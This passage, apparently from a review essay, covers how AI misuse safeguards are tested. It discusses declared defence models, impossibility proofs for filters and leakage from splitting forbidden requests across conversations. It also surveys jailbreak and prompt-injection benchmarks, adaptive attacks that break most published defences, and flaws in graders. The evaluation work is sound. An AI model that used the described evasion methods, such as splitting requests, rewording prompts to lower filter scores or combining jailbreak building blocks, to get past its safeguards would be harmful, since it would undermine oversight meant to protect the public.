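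Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's remedy is to declare a model of the defence, a written account of how it will behave in every situation that can arise. The monitor in the example has four states: no flags, one flag, two flags and banned. If every flag moves the account one step towards the ban, and no rule leads back, an evaluator can check each step and conclude that no sequence of messages, however long, lets a user continue after a third flag. This conclusion applies only to the written rules. If the real counter resets after a restart, the rules were wrong and the conclusion doesn't apply to the product.

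Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built an evaluator called SLED that does this for the permissions of AI agents. The defence they propose allows an agent's action only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to take it. SLED doesn't run a language model. It assumes that the model could propose any action the interface accepts, then works through the consequences. There are four possible outcomes:

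- SLED explores the whole declared model and finds no violation.
- It finds no violation up to a set number of steps.
- It finds a sequence of actions that breaks the rules.
- It cannot evaluate the declared model.

Only the first outcome supports a claim without a limit on length, and SLED can't show that the software matches the declaration. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example of a mismatch, an attacker controls a gateway that forwards a harmless message from one trusted person and holds back a conflicting message from another. The gateway influenced what the agent did, but the agent's records name the sender of the delivered message and not the gateway, so the paper's guarantee no longer covers the action. The paper also reports that its runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, only involved reading, so they give no evidence about how well the defence stops harmful actions.

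Declared models suit safeguards that follow explicit rules, such as bans, message limits and permission checks. Nobody can describe as briefly and completely which requests a trained filter will block, so testers of filters and refusals still have to rely on samples.

Most developers also don't need to claim that a failure will never happen. They can claim that the risk is low for the next six months and then test again, much as AISI recommends with its reassessment plans. This is reasonable if attackers need a lot of effort to reach the behaviour that nobody tested. With the resetting counter, they might need very little, since they would only have to notice the reset and wait for the next one.

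### Filters that do less work than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no adequate filter exists. Better testing would not help in those cases.

Ball and colleagues' main result concerns input filters for a powerful, untrusted model. The filter's designers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal workings when it runs. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything, and there must be many different innocent prompts. It must also run significantly faster than the model. They consider this speed requirement realistic because anyone with a filter as powerful as the model would have little need for the untrusted model, and would have to align the filter itself.

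The last assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but impossible to solve without a long, fixed amount of computation. Cryptographers have proposed candidates, but their security depends on unproven assumptions.

Under these assumptions, for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Ball and colleagues extend the result to much more powerful filters if the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. They also find related barriers for filters that can rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it.

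Their result for output filters holds even when the filter does more computation than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is itself difficult to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The assumption fits some kinds of harmful advice, but it fits misuse safeguards less well, because an expert can generally recognise working instructions for making a known pathogen, and a filter only has to approximate that judgement.

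The theorems prove that troublesome models exist. In their abstract, Ball and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that designers cannot achieve safety with filters external to the model, although they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They defend the broader conclusion with a precedent from 2016, when attackers took more than $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum by using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss odd constructions, but one case cannot show how often they lead to real attacks.

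Real safeguards meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Astra's misuse monitor begins with a fast classifier, though the reasoning model behind it narrows the gap in computation. The theorem does not apply to filters that read the model's activations, because it assumes that filters have no internal access. The paper also presents no evidence that ordinary training produces a model like the one in the proof.

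For the model in the theorem's proof, writing a harmful prompt takes about as long as writing an innocent one, while detecting it takes far more computation than the filter has. A developer therefore can't answer the theorem by saying that a safeguard only needs to make attacks take a lot of effort. It has to argue that its own model is unlike the one in the proof, with evidence from attacking or inspecting the actual system.

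### Permissible answers that add up

A filter can classify every answer correctly and still let a user assemble something forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that complex content consists of parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations, and a filter that processes one text at a time never checks the assembled content.

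The argument assumes that the user knows which parts to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this limit with the alphabet. Any useful model is allowed to output single letters, and letters make up every forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text knows which letters to ask for. The danger therefore depends on how much the user still has to learn from the model, and Glukhov and colleagues say evaluators must assess this case by case.

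The same paper makes two stricter claims about filters that judge what a text means. The first is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does something forbidden. This follows from a classic theorem about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real ones. The second is that a filter must either allow every answer or block every answer if users may have ways of decoding answers that the filter has no information about. This assumes that the model follows complicated instructions without error and that the filter judges the answer alone, and Glukhov and colleagues note that the result would not apply to a system that considers inputs and outputs together.

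A later paper by an overlapping team measures how much separate answers give away. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish security adversaries, who try to force a model to produce a forbidden text, from inferential adversaries, who try to learn the answer to a forbidden question from whatever the model will tell them. A security adversary either succeeds or fails, whereas an inferential adversary gains by degrees. If *p* is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange and *q* is the confidence afterwards, then

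leakage = *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

A rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

Now suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most *b*. For *k* answers obtained in separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

total expected leakage ≤ *k* × *b* + a term for the dependence between answers

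The extra term disappears in some cases, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker believed at the start. If *b* is 0.05, one answer might raise an attacker's confidence from 10% to about 14%. Twenty such answers have a ceiling of 1.0, enough to raise that confidence from 10% to about 57%. The true figure may be lower, since answers often repeat each other. But a tester who scored the answers one by one could find nothing forbidden in any of them and report a perfect catch rate.

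Stricter leakage limits make a safeguard less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that withholds answers at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage within the limit. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the safeguard can answer only 10% of the time, and honest users get 10% of the value they would otherwise get. To keep the combined leakage from twenty answers within 0.05, it could answer only 0.5% of the time, even without the extra term.

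No developer could set such a limit precisely for a real assistant, because that would require knowing every forbidden question, what each possible attacker already believes, and how many answers they will collect. The formula also assumes that the safeguard keeps no memory between conversations. Account monitoring does keep one, but only across accounts it can connect. In experiments with 2024 models, now well out of date, Glukhov and colleagues found that permissible answers could reveal hazardous knowledge while filters flagged few of the exchanges. Measuring how often people divide requests this way in practice would require records from deployed systems.

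Glukhov and colleagues (2023) also raise the reply that perfect prevention isn't necessary. They point out that computer security often uses access controls and user monitoring to manage problems that have no complete solution, and that detection can make attacks harder even when it can't rule them out. Under the leakage formula, if the extra term is zero, halving *b* at least doubles the number of answers an attacker needs before the ceiling reaches a given level, and every additional question gives a monitor another chance to notice the account.

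A tester can directly measure the effort an attack takes by recording how many answers, how many accounts and how much expertise a red team needed to complete a whole task. Expertise is probably the least dependable barrier of the three, because an attacker who doesn't know how the parts fit together can ask another AI system.

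## Tests with fixed attacks and tests with attackers who adapt

Few published tests measure how much effort a red team needed to complete a whole task. Most count how many static attacks get through. The tester fixes these attacks in advance and doesn't change them in response to the system. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after studying a particular safeguard or watching how it responds. Static tests require fewer resources and are easier to repeat, but a safeguard that stops every attack on a list may still fail against someone who keeps changing the attack.

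### The same request with and without an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, bases its jailbreak test on pairs of requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests in plain form to eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download. They then sent the same requests rewritten with known jailbreaks. The requests cover 11 kinds of harm, with 24 requests for each. Comparing the two sets of answers separates the effect of the attacks from a system's ordinary tendency to answer harmful requests. The difference is called the resilience gap:

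resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to rewritten requests

Across the eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Because the gap measures change, the safer of two systems can have the larger gap. A system that goes from 2% unsafe answers to 10% has a gap of 8 points, while one that goes from 40% to 42% has a gap of 2.

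The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which, given the average across all eight systems, means that the five larger ones had a mean gap of about zero. Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones, so their gaps were negative. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the size classes as preliminary because they tested so few systems.

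They suggest several causes for the negative gaps and say their results don't show which are right. The systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The automated grader may also have misread some unusual answers. The cause matters because a more capable successor may understand and answer any requests that these systems didn't understand. If a system refuses because of the style, it will probably also refuse harmless requests written that way, and may answer a harmful request in a style it hasn't seen.

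The answers to plain requests were a poor guide to which harms the attacks brought out. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Each category had 192 plain answers (24 requests to eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. One or two more would have changed that figure noticeably but would not explain the 15-point rise.

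The baseline also depends on how MLCommons chose the requests. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts through 12 systems, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, and favoured the ones that most systems handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 in each category that were short, direct and easy to rewrite. This selection ensures that most systems refuse the requests before an attack, so the test can show whether the attack overcomes the refusal. It also means 11.08% is not an estimate of how often these systems answer harmful requests in general.

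The attacker in this benchmark sends one text message, gets one answer and never adjusts. Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations, images, agents that use tools, attacks on training, and access to a model's internals. They leave closed commercial systems for later versions, partly because the terms of service may forbid such tests. They implemented 12 attacks but report results for 11, because the grader could not handle the other.

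Even static attacks can be tuned before the test begins. Maple and colleagues tried different configurations of each attack on three models and kept the most effective ones. One of these models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems they tested, and one of the attacks used it to write prompts. They noticed the overlap after running the benchmark, kept the results, and warned that this system's gap may be too large.

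### Random and expert combinations of known attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI tried all of these on commercial systems from four companies, with requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

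A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked for at least 75% of the requests in one domain, or 54 of 72. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked for at least four. A combination with a 75% success rate would pass this screen about 97% of the time, so the screening probably lost few universal jailbreaks. The 75% cut-off hides more, because a combination that works for 53 of the 72 requests is not counted as universal, though an attacker might find it very useful.

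| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,200 in each domain |

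These results date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models.

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so the success rates differ even more than the counts. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert used general experience and did not tailor the attacks to either model. The results of a static test can therefore depend heavily on who picks the attacks, even from the same collection.

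The $14,200 figure is based on the zero-failure bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 combinations on average before finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues convert the effort of this search into dollars, and they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it would cost at least $14,200.

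This holds only on average and for an attacker who searches at random in the same way. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would still have about a 14% chance of succeeding within the first 50 combinations. The expert's 500 failures are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%, which would halve the expected length of the search, although the formula is only a loose fit here because the expert didn't choose the attempts at random. All the dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

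The bound is the same $14,200 for every combination of system and domain where the random search found no jailbreaks, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It stays the same for an attacker who skips the cheap first screen, although skipping it raises the estimated costs for Gemini by six to eleven times in the domains where the search did find jailbreaks. The bound is better read as the limit of what this test could detect than as the cost of breaking a particular system. It gives no reason to rank either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above the other.

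FAR.AI left out all attacks that search for what works against the target by learning from its responses or internals, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from tests that excluded the attacks most likely to succeed against them.

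Neither FAR.AI nor MLCommons sent harmless requests, so neither can report a false positive rate. When FAR.AI sent its 360 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's interface blocked all of them before Fable 5 wrote anything. That result alone doesn't show how well the filter distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models with methods adapted to each one. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of them. For MetaSecAlign,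 a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

The table shows their results for seven defences against the prompt injections in AgentDojo. The fixed test used a single attack template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
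|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

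On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a new defence tested on that model with the same template would have shown an attack success rate of zero even if it did nothing. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of PIGuard's advantage may therefore come from blocking too much.

The adaptive attacks varied in success. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting seemed to offer real protection, lowering the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Part of that difference could be chance, because the automated attack ran only once per scenario and Nasr and colleagues say its results vary a lot between runs.

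The two kinds of test also differ in how many attempts the attacker gets. The adaptive attacker could make up to 800 queries in each scenario and needed only one success, so some of the increase may come from repeated attempts. But when the automated attack succeeded against Gemini, it usually succeeded early, after a median of 13 to 46 queries depending on the defence. An operator might have stopped many of these attacks by banning accounts after a few suspicious messages, but the tests did not include bans.

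Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and let those facing filters see each filter's confidence score. A commercial product would usually reveal less. In their tests of the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of how the defence works, and still succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about it.

The researchers say they wanted to learn whether each defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They follow the usual standard in computer security, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design. A developer who only claims that attacks take a lot of effort could object that this standard is too strict. However, the successful attacks typically needed a few dozen queries rather than thousands, which weakens that objection.

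The failure of all twelve defences does not show how often defences fail in general. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack that they thought likely to work. In the agent tests, they also left out designs that plan an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail against these designs in most of the scenarios. They note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents less useful.

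Researchers had seen similar reversals with image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. Other teams later broke defences published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks. Algorithms that needed little computation found attacks on image classifiers far more effectively than people could, but Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still often did better than algorithms at attacking language models.

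### Competitions, bounties and searches that find nothing

To test this, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Contestants wrote text meant to make an agent carry out an attacker's task, without knowing whether a defence was active. The top seven shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt, which another contestant could take over by finding a shorter one.

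The researchers compared the contestants with the automated attack on 29 scenarios that both attempted. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because several hundred people usually tried each scenario and the automated attack had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

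The share of submissions that succeeded leads to a different conclusion. Against MELON, it was at most 2.4% for any of the six models in the competition, yet contestants still produced 69 successful attacks. In some cases the share was higher with a defence than without one. On one Gemini model, for example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting could conceivably have helped the attackers, but the share also depends on who enters, and the two challenges may have attracted different amounts of weak or automated spam.

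The prize rules also affect what people look for. A contestant earned 5,000 points minus the length of the prompt in tokens, the chunks of text that models process. This rewarded short attacks and gave no extra credit for attacks that worked on many models or tasks. A developer worried about universal jailbreaks would need a rule that rewards finding them.

A bug bounty works similarly, paying outsiders who break a product's safeguards. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters, and 200 people spend a total of 2,000 hours without anyone winning. If each hour of work has the same independent chance of success, the zero-failure bound applies with hours in place of trials. With 95% confidence, the chance per hour is at most about 3 in 2,000, so a universal jailbreak takes at least 667 hours of work on average.

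The assumption about hours is the weak point, because extra hours add little if most participants try the same well-known ideas and give up after an afternoon. The people most able to find a jailbreak may also stay away, if they can sell it for more elsewhere or don't want to reveal their methods. And if the rule demands answers to all ten questions on a list, a participant who gets nine wins nothing, and an announcement that nobody won would hide that serious failure. To interpret a bounty without winners, an outsider needs to know the hours spent, the prize, the winning rule and the best result that fell short.

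Published accounts often leave some of this out. Nasr and colleagues give the prizes and the scoring rule but no total of hours. OpenAI's account of the four outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra also gives no total of hours, so readers can't calculate such a bound for their tests.

### How graders change the count

Each of these success rates depends on which answers count as harmful. Suppose an attack produces 100 answers. The model doesn't refuse in 30 of them. Of those, 20 address the question fully, and 12 would actually work. Depending on the definition, the attack success rate is 30%, 20% or 12%.

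Researchers do use definitions this far apart. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier studies and finds that some looked only for refusal phrases, while others asked whether the answer was responsive, harmful or against a company's policy. Its own standard is that an answer must show an understanding of the malicious question and reply to it completely. The paper reports that its grader agrees with human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult answers. However, the labels reflect that standard, so a complete and clear answer could count as a success even if it were wrong.

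Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a grader that checks whether an answer is correct. It splits the answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, checks that their order is workable, and scores how far someone could get by following them. Wu and colleagues applied the grader to samples of multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of the sample from one benchmark, 34.7% from the second, 22.1% from the third, and none from the fourth.

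These percentages measure disagreement between the grader and the original labels. Nobody independently determined which was right, and each sample contained only 49 to 77 answers. There is also other evidence that graders accept wrong answers. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers from models that appeared helpful while giving deliberately false information. Five existing approaches accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, and the new grader still accepted 42%. Using a different language model inside the new grader reduced that figure to 18%, so the choice of model alone can more than halve the count.

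A grader can agree closely with human labels on one set of answers and still be poor at checking facts. On 262 answers that people had labelled, the new grader was right 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT, an older grader, was right 92.0%. Yet StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of the deliberately false answers.

The right definition depends on the attacker and on the evaluator's question. A false answer could stop a novice, who may be unable to spot the wrong step, but an expert could correct the mistake and use the rest. Wu and colleagues also point out that the model should refuse some requests, such as those for synthesis routes for chemical weapons. A wrong answer to such a request is still a failure to refuse, even if nobody could use it.

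FAR.AI and MLCommons use different criteria for an unsafe answer. FAR.AI requires specific guidance that advances the attacker's goal, although it doesn't check whether the guidance is accurate. MLCommons counts an answer as unsafe if it materially helps someone cause harm or, in most categories, if it endorses the harmful behaviour or treats it as routine. A model that approved of a violent plan without adding anything useful could therefore fail the MLCommons test and pass FAR.AI's.

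FAR.AI checked its automated grader against 600 answers its staff had labelled. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These errors matter more when there is a cut-off. If the grader misses successes evenly, a combination that works for 90% of requests will score about 69%, and FAR.AI won't count it as universal.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on every request would score only about 67%, and no universal jailbreak could appear in the results. The misses can't be that even, because an earlier model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the grader's misses may partly explain why the random search found none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies' interfaces also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before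 the model answered, which is evidence of real protection. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of jailbreaks may be higher, but argue that the comparison between models still holds.

MLCommons had more trouble with grading. On a set of 859 human-labelled answers, its grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would mark at least that share of any system's answers as unsafe, but the benchmark's average under attack is only 18.65%. The labelled set was probably much harder to judge than the benchmark, where many answers must be plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results.

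The labels are also less certain because a single person labelled all but the first 40 answers. Nine people independently labelled those 40 and agreed closely on the final verdict, with a score of 0.88.

Comparing paired requests doesn't cancel the grader's mistakes if the grader makes more of them when judging answers to attacks. Suppose a system gives 10% unsafe answers in both conditions, and the grader catches all of them. If the grader also flags 2% of the safe answers to plain requests and 8% of the safe answers to rewritten ones, the measured gap will be 5.4 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge and that the errors may not cancel. For the same reason, they decided not to publish results for each system and kind of harm until they can attach proper margins of error.

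### What a fixed test can establish

A static test gives much stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes, because a failure depends less on the assumed attacker. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 broke Grok 4.5, and those would also work for someone with more skill, better feedback or a larger budget. If none had worked, a more capable attacker might still have succeeded by trying something else.

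FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this asymmetry. The standard calls for safeguards that stop every known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing dangerous help. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer can meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use. On this view, a system that fails lacks protections it could have had, though one that passes may still be insecure. That seems a reasonable minimum, although a limit on false positives would make the standard stronger.

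The MLCommons average of 18.65% is the success rate for someone who picks an attack without knowing which ones work best. The most effective category of attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several others did so less than 15% of the time. An attacker who has read the literature would start with the most effective category, and one who could retry would do better still. A developer estimating how much misuse to expect should therefore give the effective attacks more weight than the average does.

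Fixed tests also let evaluators compare one version of a system with the next. FAR.AI ran the same combinations on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other domains. This comparison would be difficult with a human red team, because its members learn from the first round and may do better in the second for that reason alone. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

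The comparison works only if the test stays the same. MLCommons reported an average gap of 19.8 points in an earlier version of its benchmark and 7.57 points in the new one, but it changed the systems, requests, attacks and grader between versions. Maple and colleagues say the drop is not direct evidence of safer models.

Keeping a test constant creates another problem, since developers can train their systems on attacks they know about. MLCommons tries to prevent this by keeping its exact attacks secret and letting authorised reviewers inspect them. This protects the test but prevents most outsiders from repeating it. FAR.AI relies more on the number of possible combinations, which makes its test hard to pass by memorising particular prompts.

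Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to try as hard as they can to break a defence, and to treat it as promising only if they fail. They don't accept success on a fixed set of attacks as evidence that a defence is robust. Developers who follow this advice can still run fixed tests on every release to check quickly whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks that red teams discover into reusable tests, so that attacks found by adaptive attackers are added to the fixed set for every later version.

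## How thresholds and random variation affect a single safeguard

When testers rerun a fixed set of attacks on a new release, they usually record one pass or fail for each request. A filter's result depends on whether the request's score crossed a threshold, but the record omits how close the score was to it. If a model picks its words partly at random, its result also depends on chance. A safeguard with a good record may therefore do much worse against someone who rewords a request or sends it again.

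### What happens when scores drop

As an illustration, suppose a filter's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its scores for harmful requests follow a second bell curve with the same spread and a higher mean. The filter has an AUC of 0.93, so a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one 93% of the time. For two such curves,

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

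where *d* is the distance between the means in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.93 means that *d* is about 2.09.

An operator who wants to block only 1% of harmless requests has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. That is higher than the average harmful score, so the filter catches only about 41% of harmful requests. The AUC looks better because it averages over every threshold, including many that would block far too many harmless requests.

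Now suppose attackers find a style of writing that lowers the scores of harmful requests by one standard deviation.

| False positive rate | Catch rate before the change | Catch rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 41% | 11% |
| 5% | 67% | 29% |
| 10% | 79% | 42% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the catch rate falls from 41% to 11%. To catch 41% again, the operator would have to lower the threshold by one standard deviation, which would raise the false positive rate to about 9%.

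Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and an attack could change their spread as well as their mean. But someone who knows only the catch rate can't work out how many more harmful requests would get through if their scores dropped. Developers could show this by publishing a chart of the score distributions for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests under attack, with the threshold marked. The chart would give attackers little help, because it wouldn't show how any particular request scored.

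How far a request scores above the threshold also affects how well a filter withstands rewording. Suppose each rewording moves a request's score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A request that starts one unit above the threshold gets through about 2.3% of the time, so 100 independent rewordings have a 90% chance of at least one success. For a request that starts two units above, that chance is only about 0.3%. A test that sends each request once, in its original wording, would record both as caught.

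### An audit of what six defences assume

A drop in scores may mean that a filter needs a better threshold, or that it measures something attackers don't need to change. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried to find out which by auditing six published defences that work on the input. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption it relies on and asked whether their attacks could satisfy it. Before looking at the data, they fixed their predictions of how the results should look if the assumption was false.

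The audit used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most of the defences were designed to stop attacks that add machine-generated strings to a request, but the audit's prompts were fluent prose, such as role play, and contained no such strings. Without any defence, the prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time on average.

| Defence | Assumption | Expected sign of failure | Result |
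|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (makes random character changes in ten copies, then takes a vote) | Small changes break the attack | Success no lower than without the defence | 15.17% success |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes text from the end and filters what remains) | The attack sits in one block at the end | Same success however much it deletes | 13.16% success at all three depths |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing (masks 30% of the text and has the model fill it in) | Filling the gaps removes the attack | Results follow the undefended model, with noise | 10.66% success |
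| Semantic Smoothing (paraphrases the prompt seven times, then takes a vote) | Paraphrasing breaks the attack | Success no lower than without the defence | 16.00% success |
| Perplexity filter (blocks text that a language model finds improbable) | Attacks look improbable | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections in 3,000 records; 11.53% success |
| Sequential monitor (adds up evidence over a conversation) | Suspicion grows from turn to turn | Few alarms, or late ones | Alarms in 12.11% of successful attacks |

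The clearest result is for Erase-and-Check, where success stayed at 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Deleting more would probably not help, though a developer who saw only the 13.16% might try it. Adjusting the perplexity filter's threshold would not have helped either, because the attacks scored no higher than ordinary text, and any threshold that caught them would also have blocked most harmless requests.

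Other predictions were too loose to test much. For example, "results follow the undefended model, with noise" would fit almost any outcome, including those for Self-Denoised Smoothing, where the attack success rate halved from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4.

Pratap and colleagues also report that defences sometimes made models less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of a model and a single-turn defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They calculate that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. However, they did not adjust for making 30 comparisons, so one or two differences this large would not be surprising.

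The perplexity filter's results help show how noisy the figures are. The filter flagged nothing, so it can't have made a model more willing to answer. Yet Gemma 4 answered 5% of the prompts in the runs with the filter, and refused all of them in the runs without a defence. Chance or some difference in procedure must have moved this figure by five points, and six of the eleven increases are no larger than that.

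The monitor was published without a rule for adding up evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose their own, and versions with other rules may not fail in the same way. Their version raised an alarm in 306 of 2,526 successful attacks and in 523 of the 3,474 conversations that ended safely. They count the 523 as false alarms, but these conversations came from a test of multi-turn attacks, and an alarm on a failed attack isn't necessarily a mistake.

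The attackers in this audit did not adapt to the defences, so these failures are much stronger evidence than a pass would have been. The audit also did not measure how often the single-turn defences block or spoil harmless requests.

Pratap and colleagues turn the method into a short audit that a developer can run before deployment. The developer writes down the assumption and calculates whether any promised guarantee can apply. For example, a unanimous vote among six altered copies is enough to show with 95% confidence that most such copies would get the same verdict, but a unanimous vote among five is not. The developer then reports both increases and decreases in attack success, and tries at least one multi-turn attack, which can reveal weaknesses that single-turn tests miss. DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 single-turn prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time.

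### Refusals that change from one run to the next

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. A model can therefore refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He sent each model each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

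The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across models. When he counted it as compliance, the average fell to 17.8%.

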